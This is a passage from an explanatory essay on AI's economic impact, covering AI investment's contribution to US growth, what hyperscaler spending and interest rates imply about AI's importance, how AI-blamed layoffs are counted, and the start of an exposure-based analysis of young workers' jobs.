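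Some estimates are still high. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimated in November 2026 that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is close to the Federal Reserve economists' first-quarter figure before subtracting imports, and well above any figure consistent with Chinn's third-quarter comparison.

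### Why the economy would have grown without AI

An article in an IMF magazine (2026) states that "stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker." Simply subtracting AI from GDP overstates the loss, because a good part of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses. When Furman published the 92 percent figure, he reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss.

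There are signs of such a trade-off. Furman notes that private investment outside computers, communication equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, by the economist Dean Baker (2026), cites widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, and notes that computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter.

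But AI can't explain the whole decline. Factory construction was bound to drop as the 2022 CHIPS Act subsidies ran down. Baker adds that deportations have worsened the shortage of builders. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) attributes the fall in housing investment to high mortgage rates, and Baker is not convinced that AI is the main reason long-term interest rates have risen.

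Estimating what GDP and unemployment would have been without the AI build-out requires a model of the whole economy. Furman used one that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. He first found that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers, communication equipment and data centres had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, with imports accounting for about 1 percentage point of that. Using the model, and allowing for the Federal Reserve to respond with higher interest rates, he then estimated that the build-out made GDP about 0.3 percent higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage point lower.

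That 0.3 percent is the effect on the level of GDP after a little more than two years. It amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, in an economy that has been growing by more than 2 percent a year. Furman warns that this is only one model. The result also depends on the economy already being close to full employment. In a slump, with builders and electricians out of work, the same spending would have added more to GDP because it would have displaced less other activity.

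Using a simpler method, Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global find a larger effect. They estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percent larger than it would have been if technology investment had kept to its 2011–2022 trend. They count more categories than Furman, including research, all software and power construction. Comparing spending with its trend also doesn't account for where the workers and money would otherwise have gone.

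### What the investment figures leave out

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks people who say AI is keeping the country out of recession could mean two things. One is that AI investment is supporting the economy directly. The other is that hopes for AI have pushed up share prices, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. That spending counts as consumption in GDP, so none of the estimates above include it.

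The stock market boom may matter as much as the data centres. When Furman adds it to his simulation, the effect on GDP doubles to 0.6 percent. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of consumption growth in 2025 to the rise in wealth. Only part of that rise is due to AI, since households also own houses and shares in other industries. By Furman's count, seven companies at the centre of the AI build-out account for about two-fifths of the gain in US share values since ChatGPT appeared.

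Knightley puts the effect of AI wealth on spending at 0.44 percent of GDP. He starts from a $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022, assumes that they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, and spreads the total of about $500 billion over the three and a half years. This overstates AI's contribution by crediting it with the entire rise. But economists usually take a figure like 1.5 cents to mean spending every year, which would make the effect more than three times as large. Estimates of wealth effects are too rough to be accurate to two decimal places.

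Investment figures also omit AI services. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and computing that a foreign company rents from an American data centre counts as an export. A carmaker's subscription for its staff does not count separately, because its cost is already part of the price of the cars. To include services, Carpinelli and colleagues also measured growth by industry, adding up the output of computer makers, data processors and computer-services firms. These industries accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, although much of what they sell is ordinary IT.

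The household market is still tiny. Only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month, according to bank data that Knightley cites. Sales to businesses are larger, but they raise GDP only if those businesses then produce more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small. They expect it to grow, and if it does, it will eventually matter far more than the construction.

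### Whether the economy depends on AI spending

The accounts give little support to the claim that data centres alone keep the American economy growing. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than technology investment net of imports in each quarter. This comparison somewhat overstates consumers' contribution, because their spending includes imported goods that have not been subtracted. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas quoted by Rainey, says the AI build-out supports the economy but is "not the only thing driving economic growth."

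Imports would also fall if the spending stopped, which would limit the damage to US growth. When a company cancels a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both fall by $100, and the Taiwanese factory loses the sale. Lost work for American builders, electricians and power-equipment makers would reduce US output directly. The larger risk is probably a fall in share prices. *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who calls the economy "increasingly reliant on AI gains" and the spending they encourage among richer households. Furman's model suggests that an end to both the construction and the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year, well short of a recession, though he questions whether the model is right about this.

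Premise 1 holds in a modest form. AI spending is large enough to affect growth, interest rates and trade, but the economy could grow without it. That also weakens a common argument against regulating the industry. According to Gizmodo, President Trump wrote in November 2025 that too many state rules threatened to undermine AI investment as a "Growth Engine". If most of the equipment comes from abroad, a rule that slowed construction would reduce US output by much less than the headline spending suggests.

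## Whether large spending shows that the technology is important

In Premise 2, the spending serves as evidence about the technology. The hyperscalers can see how much their customers use AI, and those that build their own models can test them before the public does. They are also spending heavily on the basis of what they see. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Executives can praise AI without spending anything, but few would give up $147 billion of cash for a technology they thought useless. An outsider might reasonably conclude that the companies have private evidence of AI's value.

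Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the jump in AI investment to estimate the rise in productivity that would justify it. They assume that the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, and that the last dollar invested only just earns its cost of capital. On these assumptions, the spending they project through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030, and further breakthroughs could raise the total to 58 points. Both figures are far above what economists usually get by adding up the tasks that AI can speed up. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimates a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years this way.

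The calculation shows what managers would have to believe if they were investing only for the return on new AI business. It can't show that those beliefs are correct, and companies have other reasons to spend.

### Spending because rivals spend

Suppose two companies share a market that yields $100 billion of profit, and an AI system costs $20 billion to build. The system does not increase the total, but if only one company builds one, that company takes $80 billion. The table shows what one company earns after paying for any system it builds.

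| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not build | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Company builds | $60 billion | $30 billion |

Each company is $10 billion better off if it builds, whatever its rival does. So both build, and each earns $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have earned if neither had built. An outsider who sees $40 billion of investment may infer that AI has created a lot of value, but it only had to be good enough to make customers switch.

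Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, applies the idea to the large AI companies, for which falling behind could be fatal while overinvesting only costs money. Heaton, in *AI is a bet we're forced to make*, similarly argues that it may be rational for the technology giants to spend heavily now to protect the positions they already hold.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimates how much a race inflates investment. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much where demand responds less to price. If those ratios held for the four companies' 2026 spending guidance of $720–740 billion, only about $240–490 billion would be worth spending. Even the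 lower figure is close to what they spent in 2024. A race can therefore explain much of the spending, but that doesn't mean AI is worthless.

### What executives say about their motives

In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that an AI bubble was "quite possible", Molla reports in *Zuckerberg*. He said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that "the risk is higher on the other side." According to Fortune (2025), he feared that superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, might be possible in three years and that Meta would have built too slowly.

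One can reason this way without thinking that superintelligence is likely. Suppose Meta would waste $200 billion by overbuilding if superintelligence did not arrive, and lose $1.8 trillion by building too slowly if it did. Building is then the better bet whenever the chance of superintelligence is above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the expected loss is $180 billion either way. Meta's spending is evidence that Zuckerberg thinks the payoff would be huge, but much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks superintelligence is.

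Andy Jassy puts more weight on demand. On Amazon's earnings call in October 2026, he called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", and the company predicted that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's $578 billion in signed contracts gives that view some support, and is better evidence of AI's importance than a fear of rivals. But Amazon made these claims while explaining negative free cash flow to its shareholders, and some AI customers pay their suppliers with money those suppliers invested in them.

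Quartz's *Is the AI boom actually a bubble?* collects other executives' views from 2025. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, said that American companies were spending "to win on a geopolitical basis", which is a different aim from profit. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought investors as a whole were overexcited. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the boom "a kind of industrial bubble" and said in the same appearance that AI would change every industry. Like Derek Thompson in 2025, Bezos evidently thinks both can be true.

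### How far the spending should change one's mind

A small calculation shows how much the race matters. Someone might think, before hearing about the spending, that there is a 20 percent chance that AI will transform the economy. They might put the chance of spending on this scale at 90 percent if AI is going to transform the economy and 30 percent if it is not. Out of 100 possible futures, AI transforms the economy in 20, and 18 of those have the spending. Of the other 80, 24 also have it. The spending therefore occurs in 42 futures, and AI transforms the economy in 18 of them, so the person's estimate rises from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

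Now suppose the companies are in a race and would probably spend this much anyway. The second probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and everything else stays the same.

| Out of 100 possible futures | Companies judge for themselves | Companies race |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative, with the spending | 18 | 18 |
| Not transformative, with the spending | 24 | 56 |
| Chance that AI is transformative, given the spending | 43% | 24% |

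The spending more than doubles the person's estimate in the first case and moves it by four points in the second. The inputs are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure them, but the comparison shows that people disagree mainly about how likely the spending would have been if the technology were going to disappoint. Almost everyone agrees that the spending would be very likely if the technology were going to succeed.

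Counting the same evidence several times can cause an even bigger error. If four companies had decided independently, and the 0.9 and 0.3 applied to each of them, the estimate would rise from 20 to 95 percent. But the hyperscalers read the same research, hire from the same small pool of specialists and watch one another's guidance. If three of them are copying the fourth, the estimate should still be 43 percent. The chipmakers that expand to fill the hyperscalers' orders and the lenders that finance the buildings add little evidence, because they are largely relying on the same forecast of demand.

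The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) observes that the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all grew out of real breakthroughs and attracted more capital than the returns could justify. This suggests that a boom is better evidence that a technology is real than that its investors will get their money back. But famous booms are a biased sample, since people tend to forget the technologies that failed.

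### What interest rates imply

The bond market is a useful second source of evidence, because people who lend money to the US government for 30 years aren't trying to match a rival's data centre. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

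They use a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which some forecasters think advanced AI could bring, gives a real rate of 31 percent. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or bond investors were badly wrong. They offered this as one model to weigh among several.

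The formula treats the economy as if one typical person received all the gains, and several replies criticize that simplification. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen in such a model if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds expect to consume less. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality, arguing that the rich have more influence on asset prices and that growth of 30 percent would almost certainly benefit nearly everyone. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially. Whether AI raises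 or lowers interest rates therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

Another reply, by Nicholas Decker in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth may take the form of better goods. If a dollar will buy something far better in 20 years, people have a reason to save it. Uncertainty can also hold interest rates down, because people save more when they can't predict the future. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

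Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue far more than government spending. Investors accept a lower yield on safer debt. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise the value of outstanding US debt by $1.3 trillion. They acknowledge that the argument fails if Congress uses the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did in the early 2000s.

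Bond investors appear to react to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the falls mean investors were lowering their growth forecasts or their estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance. Under other explanations, investors could have been raising their growth forecasts. The study is decent evidence that investors think AI matters, but it doesn't show whether they expect it to make people richer.

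Interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote, though AI is probably not the main reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. If AI had caused the rise, the rate would probably have jumped when AI news came out. But over the three-day windows around model releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explains perhaps a fifth of the increase, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method could miss gradual changes in beliefs about AI between releases. Their result is also not fully independent of Andrews and Farboodi's, because both rely on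 release dates.

Long-term yields rose further in 2026, which the BIS links to the conflict in Iran, the prospect of higher inflation and worries about government debt. In *Proof Pending* (2026), the asset manager AllianceBernstein instead interprets high long-term yields as a sign that investors expect AI to raise growth. That is possible, but the evidence from model releases counts against it. Even if AI explained the whole 1-point rise in the natural rate, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 would imply one extra percentage point of growth a year. That would be a remarkable change for the American economy, but far below 30 percent.

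Interest rates are therefore hard to reconcile with a confident, widely shared expectation of explosive growth within a few years. They are consistent with almost any milder expectation, including that the technology will matter a great deal or that it will disappoint, so they give little support to premise 2.

### Why a mistaken bet also matters

Someone who ends up at a 24 percent chance of a transformed economy still has good reason to follow the subject. If the transformation doesn't happen, the companies will still have spent the money, signed the contracts and taken on the debt. *The AI investment race* finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that rushing to commit early with borrowed money makes a bust more likely. Rivalry between the companies therefore makes the spending more dangerous if the technology disappoints, as well as weaker evidence that the technology is important.

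## What it means when an employer blames AI for layoffs

According to premise 3, AI is already causing job losses. The evidence people cite most often is the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which sorts the job cuts that US-based employers announce by the reason each employer gives. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 cuts and cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January through November they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

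Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period, mostly because the mass dismissals of federal workers in early 2025 had ended. Government employers account for 82 percent of the drop through July. Because the total shrank, AI's share of cuts grew faster than the number of cuts attributed to it. AI-attributed cuts rose to 2.6 times their 2025 level, while their share of all cuts more than quadrupled, from under 5 percent to 21 percent.

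### How a cut becomes an AI cut

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns each job cut one reason. In its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), the 25 categories of reasons add up exactly to the year's total of 477,033 cuts. So if an employer blames AI, weak sales and high costs for the same 1,000 cuts, the firm has to choose where to count them.

Two cases from July show how the firm tracking layoffs classifies them. Visa announced a 7 percent workforce reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and the tracking firm listed those cuts under AI. After adopting software from Datavant, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed patients' treatment. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. The tracking firm listed those cuts under "Technological Update (possibly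 AI)", which is not part of its AI total.

The firm therefore counts Visa's cuts as AI layoffs even though the company was talking about the future, and leaves out Montefiore's even though the software was in place before the nurses lost their jobs. That rule is reasonable for a firm that can only record what employers say, but it means the AI total can change when employers start explaining cuts differently. The firm put 20,219 cuts in the borderline technology category in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026 it put only the 12 nurses there, plus 1,353 cuts under plain automation.

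Some employers may have started to say "AI" where they used to say "technology", but that can't explain the whole increase. Adding all 20,219 cuts blamed on technology to the 54,836 that employers blamed on AI in 2025 gives about 75,000, and employers had already blamed AI for 112,713 by July 2026. They may also have relabelled cuts they would once have called restructuring, and nobody can tell how many.

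### Why the monthly figure jumps around

The number of cuts that cite AI changes enormously from one month to the next.

| Period | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
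| August and September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page with a running news feed. The May figures come from the futures exchange operator CME Group (2026). The AI figures for December 2025 and for August and September 2026 are differences between the firm's running totals.

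The monthly figure jumps because a few large employers can dominate it, so its 97 percent fall between May and October does not mean that AI got worse at office work. In November, one of those employers was probably Procter & Gamble (P&G). On 19 November it said that it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its manufacturing and logistics jobs by 2030. P&G has 52,000 employees in those areas across 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), so a 30 percent cut would be 15,600 jobs.

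That number is close to two of the November counts. Blumenfeld reports that Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and that consumer products companies had 16,807. The firm records the announced figure even when an employer gives a range or a plan that takes several years, and it sometimes lists cuts under the location of the company's headquarters. So it looks as if the firm counted the top of P&G's worldwide range as cuts in Ohio in November. If it also attributed them all to AI, P&G made up about three-quarters of the month's AI total, and all other employers together cited AI for only about 5,400 cuts. Some of the "US job cuts" in November's headlines may then be jobs in European factories that will last until 2029.

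### AI-attributed cuts beside all layoffs

The official measure of layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces each month how many people they hired and how many left. Its figure for layoffs and discharges includes nearly everyone whose employer ended the job, from laid-off programmers to shop assistants whose Christmas contracts ran out. That figure averaged roughly 1.7 million a month in 2025. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,900 a month from January to November 2026, less than 1 percent of the 2025 average. November's 20,992 would be about 1.2 percent.

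The job cuts that the Challenger firm records, for every reason, come to only about 4 percent of the official number of layoffs, because most employers who let people go never announce it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that AI causes less than 1 percent of layoffs. AI may be a less common reason among employers who make no announcement, since a restaurant that dismisses two waiters in a slow month is unlikely to be replacing them with software. But Challenger's count would also miss most small firms that replace a copywriter or a bookkeeper with AI.

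Announced job cuts are also a poor guide to the layoffs that follow. In October 2025 they nearly tripled from the month before, yet Shawn DuBravac, the head of a research firm, told S&P Global (2025) that layoffs that month were only "a bit firmer" than in 2019. The same thing may have happened in November 2026, when announced cuts jumped by 71 percent but new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Some of the gap is delay, because people with severance pay may claim later. But some announced cuts never lead to claims, because, as CME Group (2025) notes, an announced cut can be a closed vacancy or a dropped hiring plan, and the employer may never carry it out.

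### Four things an employer may mean

An employer that blames AI for layoffs may already be using software to do the work (*replacement*). It may be cutting staff now because it expects software to do their work later (*anticipation*). It may be moving money from wages to chips, data centres or AI specialists (*funding*). Or it may be cutting jobs for some other reason and citing AI as a respectable explanation (*AI washing*).

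| | Would the job exist without AI? | Does the cut show that AI can do the work? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes | Yes, if service holds up | The tool was in use before the cut, on the same tasks |
| Anticipation | Yes | No | Targets and dates, with the tools still to come |
| Funding | Yes | No | AI spending rises as the wage bill is cut, while sales are healthy |
| AI washing | No | No | Falling sales, past overhiring or a merger, and no named task |

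Replacement, anticipation and funding are all ways AI causes job losses, but only replacement is evidence of what the technology can do. Funding is the direct link between AI budgets and job cuts, and it works through depreciation. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers that will last six years. Its depreciation rises by $10 billion a year, and its profit falls by the same amount until the servers bring in revenue. If it then lays off 10,000 people who each cost $300,000 a year, it recovers $3 billion of that annual profit. The remaining staff do more work or the company gives up some projects, but software has not taken over anyone's tasks. The 10,000 jobs would still exist if the company had not bought the servers, even if the servers turned out to be useless.

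This explanation is limited because layoffs can make a big AI budget look better in the quarterly accounts but can't pay for it. A year of saved wages covers 30 percent of the extra depreciation but only 5 percent of the $60 billion in cash.

### Replacement: Allstate, and two companies that changed their minds

The insurer Allstate, which cited AI as a factor in the job cuts it announced in late 2026, has a working AI system. Its chief executive, Thomas Wilson, told investors that the company had expanded its AI assistant to handle "millions of service calls" and planned to add more capabilities in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026).

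An assistant that handles millions of calls may replace fewer jobs than one would think. If Allstate's assistant takes three million calls a year, and each would have kept a person busy for six minutes, it saves 300,000 hours. That is the work of 200 agents who each spend 1,500 hours a year on the phone. With ten million calls, it would be about 670 agents. These inputs are guesses, and some callers surely end up talking to a person anyway. Insurers as a group announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most the Challenger firm has ever recorded for them in a month. Unless Allstate's share of those cuts was small, or its assistant takes far more calls than this, the assistant can't have replaced everyone Allstate cut. The rest would have to be cuts made in anticipation of AI or ordinary cost cutting.

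The best test of whether AI has replaced workers is what happens after the job cuts, and some companies have found that they still needed people. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring customer-service staff again.

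The bank had misjudged what its bot could do, but Klarna kept its assistant, which went on answering a large share of customers, and hired people for the conversations it handled badly. So rehiring doesn't prove that the original claim was false, and a company that never rehires may just be accepting worse service. Both examples date from 2024 and 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

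### Anticipation: Procter & Gamble and Block

P&G's plan is mostly a forecast, since the company is still adding automation to its supply chain and expects to need fewer workers to run it. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) quotes Luc Reynaert, the executive in charge, on the skills that workers will need "to scale and optimize these technologies". Much of this automation is presumably the ordinary factory kind, which long predates today's AI.

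P&G also has financial reasons for the cuts. Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026) describes the target as part of a programme to save up to $10 billion over four financial years. TMTPost's *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工* reports that the company expected higher commodity prices to cost it an extra $1.4 billion in the current financial year. A company under that pressure would have looked for savings in its factories even without AI, though perhaps not on this scale.

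It is too early to know how many people will lose their jobs, and P&G could reach its target with few layoffs. If 7 percent of these workers left voluntarily each year and the company replaced none, the workforce would shrink by a quarter in four years. The target also includes contractors, whose contracts P&G can let run out. The jobs would still be gone, which matters to people who would have applied for them, but P&G would not have dismissed 15,600 people.

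In February 2026 Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, going from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey told shareholders that the business was strong and that AI tools let a much smaller team do more. His engineers were already using such tools, so AI may already have been doing some of the work of the people who were cut. But the company was also acting on what it expected AI to do, because no company can test in advance how it will run without 40 percent of its staff, and Dorsey said he preferred one large cut to a series of small ones as the tools improved.

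Block is also a favourite example of AI washing, for good reason. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 four years later. Dorsey capped its headcount at 12,000 in 2023, when AI could do far less programming than it can now, so he evidently already thought the company was too big. Earlier overstaffing probably explains some of the reduction, but it doesn't easily explain a cut to 6,000, half of his own cap. Dorsey's account will look right if Block keeps growing for several years at that size, but the sceptics' account will look right if it quietly hires in the same departments or pays contractors to do the work.

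### Funding: Meta and Atlassian

Meta has come close to saying that it is cutting jobs to help pay for AI. In April 2026 it told employees that it would lay off about a tenth of them, roughly 8,000 people, to run the company more efficiently and to offset its other investments. By far the largest of those investments is in data centres and chips. Meta's revenue was growing by about a quarter a year, so weak sales can't have been the reason for the layoffs.

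If each of the 8,000 people laid off cost Meta $350,000 a year, the company saves $2.8 billion a year, or 2 percent of the roughly $140 billion of capital spending it plans for 2026. Spread over six years, that spending adds about $23 billion in annual depreciation, and the savings cover about an eighth of it. The true figure for depreciation is lower because buildings last longer than servers. So Meta did not need these layoffs to build its data centres. They are better understood as a way to show shareholders some restraint while it spends heavily.

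Meta had a motive for its job cuts besides funding AI. Mark Zuckerberg had said in January that single talented employees were finishing projects that used to need large teams, which amounts to claiming that AI can replace workers. Employers often have both motives, and when a memo gives both, readers can't tell how many jobs the company would have cut for either one alone.

Atlassian, an Australian maker of office software, was among the technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs in 2026, as CFi.CN notes. In March it announced cuts of about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and said the savings would help pay for AI development and sales to large companies. Atlassian doesn't build giant data centres, so its case suggests that job cuts to fund AI can spread to companies that buy or develop it on a much smaller scale, where wage savings are a much larger part of the AI budget.

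### AI washing, and why it is hard to prove

Amazon's layoffs show that an employer's explanation may reveal little about whether AI caused job cuts. In June 2025 Andy Jassy told employees that he expected AI to reduce the number of office staff over the next few years. In October the company announced 14,000 office job cuts, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote in the memo that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture, by which he meant too many layers of management, and not really about money or, for the moment, even AI. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026.

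Amazon's October cuts were made in anticipation of AI, were AI washing, or were neither, depending on which statement one believes. Jassy's last explanation is plausible because Amazon had hired very fast during the pandemic. It is also the explanation least likely to upset employees who were being asked to use AI every day. Whatever he says, Amazon may also have cut jobs to help fund its AI spending, since its free cash flow has since turned negative. Cutting 30,000 jobs at $250,000 each would save $7.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $42.4 billion shortfall. Amazon gave most of the 14,000 employees affected in October 90 days to look for another position in the company, so some may never have left.

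A practical test for AI washing is whether the employer can name the work affected. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that an AI plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns looks a lot like plain cost cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told the magazine that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Allstate would pass the test because it can point to service calls, but Visa's announcement would raise doubts. The test is less useful when an employer cuts jobs to pay for servers. AI is the true reason for those cuts, even though it hasn't taken over any task the employer could name.

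### Why the count can be too high or too low

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role and reasons to hide it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, says that naming AI can win over investors while driving away employees and applicants. He thinks employers have swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it." Block's shares jumped by more than 20 percent in after-hours trading when it announced its layoffs. It also raised its profit forecast that day, so the AI explanation can't account for the whole rise, but other chief executives will have noticed. A company also sounds more modern and better run if it blames AI rather than weak demand or its own overhiring.

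Employers have reason to keep quiet about AI layoffs because staff, unions and politicians may object. Montefiore's contract required it to meet union leaders if it replaced workers with AI, so it had a strong reason to deny doing so. Andy Challenger expects employers to become more careful about what they announce as governments start to regulate AI layoffs, which would make the count of those layoffs less reliable. Job cuts made to pay for AI are especially easy to miss because an employer can truthfully call them cost cutting or restructuring. Challenger's firm recorded 92,178 cuts in those two categories between January and July 2026. If one in ten of them were made to pay for AI, the firm's AI total for those months would be about 9,200 too low.

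The biggest gap in the count of job cuts blamed on AI is jobs that employers never advertise. If 100 people leave a 1,000-person department every year and the manager decides that AI makes half of the replacements unnecessary, the department loses 50 jobs a year without announcing any layoffs. American employers hire a little over five million people a month. If AI led them to hire 1 percent fewer, the loss would be about 50,000 jobs a month, nearly four times the average monthly number of cuts they blame on AI. Such losses would fall mostly on people looking for work, including those looking for a first job. Economists have to search for these losses in payroll records.

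## Whether AI explains the fall in young workers' jobs

Payroll records show who had a job each month, but not which jobs employers decided not to fill. To look for those missing jobs, economists score each occupation for AI exposure, track employment by age and exposure, and compare the changes. If AI is reducing employment, occupations that consist mostly of tasks AI can do should be shrinking relative to others, whatever reasons employers give.

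### How researchers score an occupation

The most widely used exposure scores come from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who published them in *Science* in 2024. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate every task listed for each occupation in a US government database. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, one-half if the model would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four score 1, four score one-half and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6.

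This score describes what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, is based on actual use. The AI company Anthropic matches the requests people send its model, Claude, with the tasks of each occupation. It separates requests in which the user hands over a whole task (automation) from those in which the user works on the task with the model.

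### A difference-in-differences calculation

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a "Canaries Dashboard" that uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrank by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 2 percent a year in the least exposed fifth.

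Suppose each group had started with 1,000 young workers.

| | November 2022 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 1,000 | 876 | −124 |
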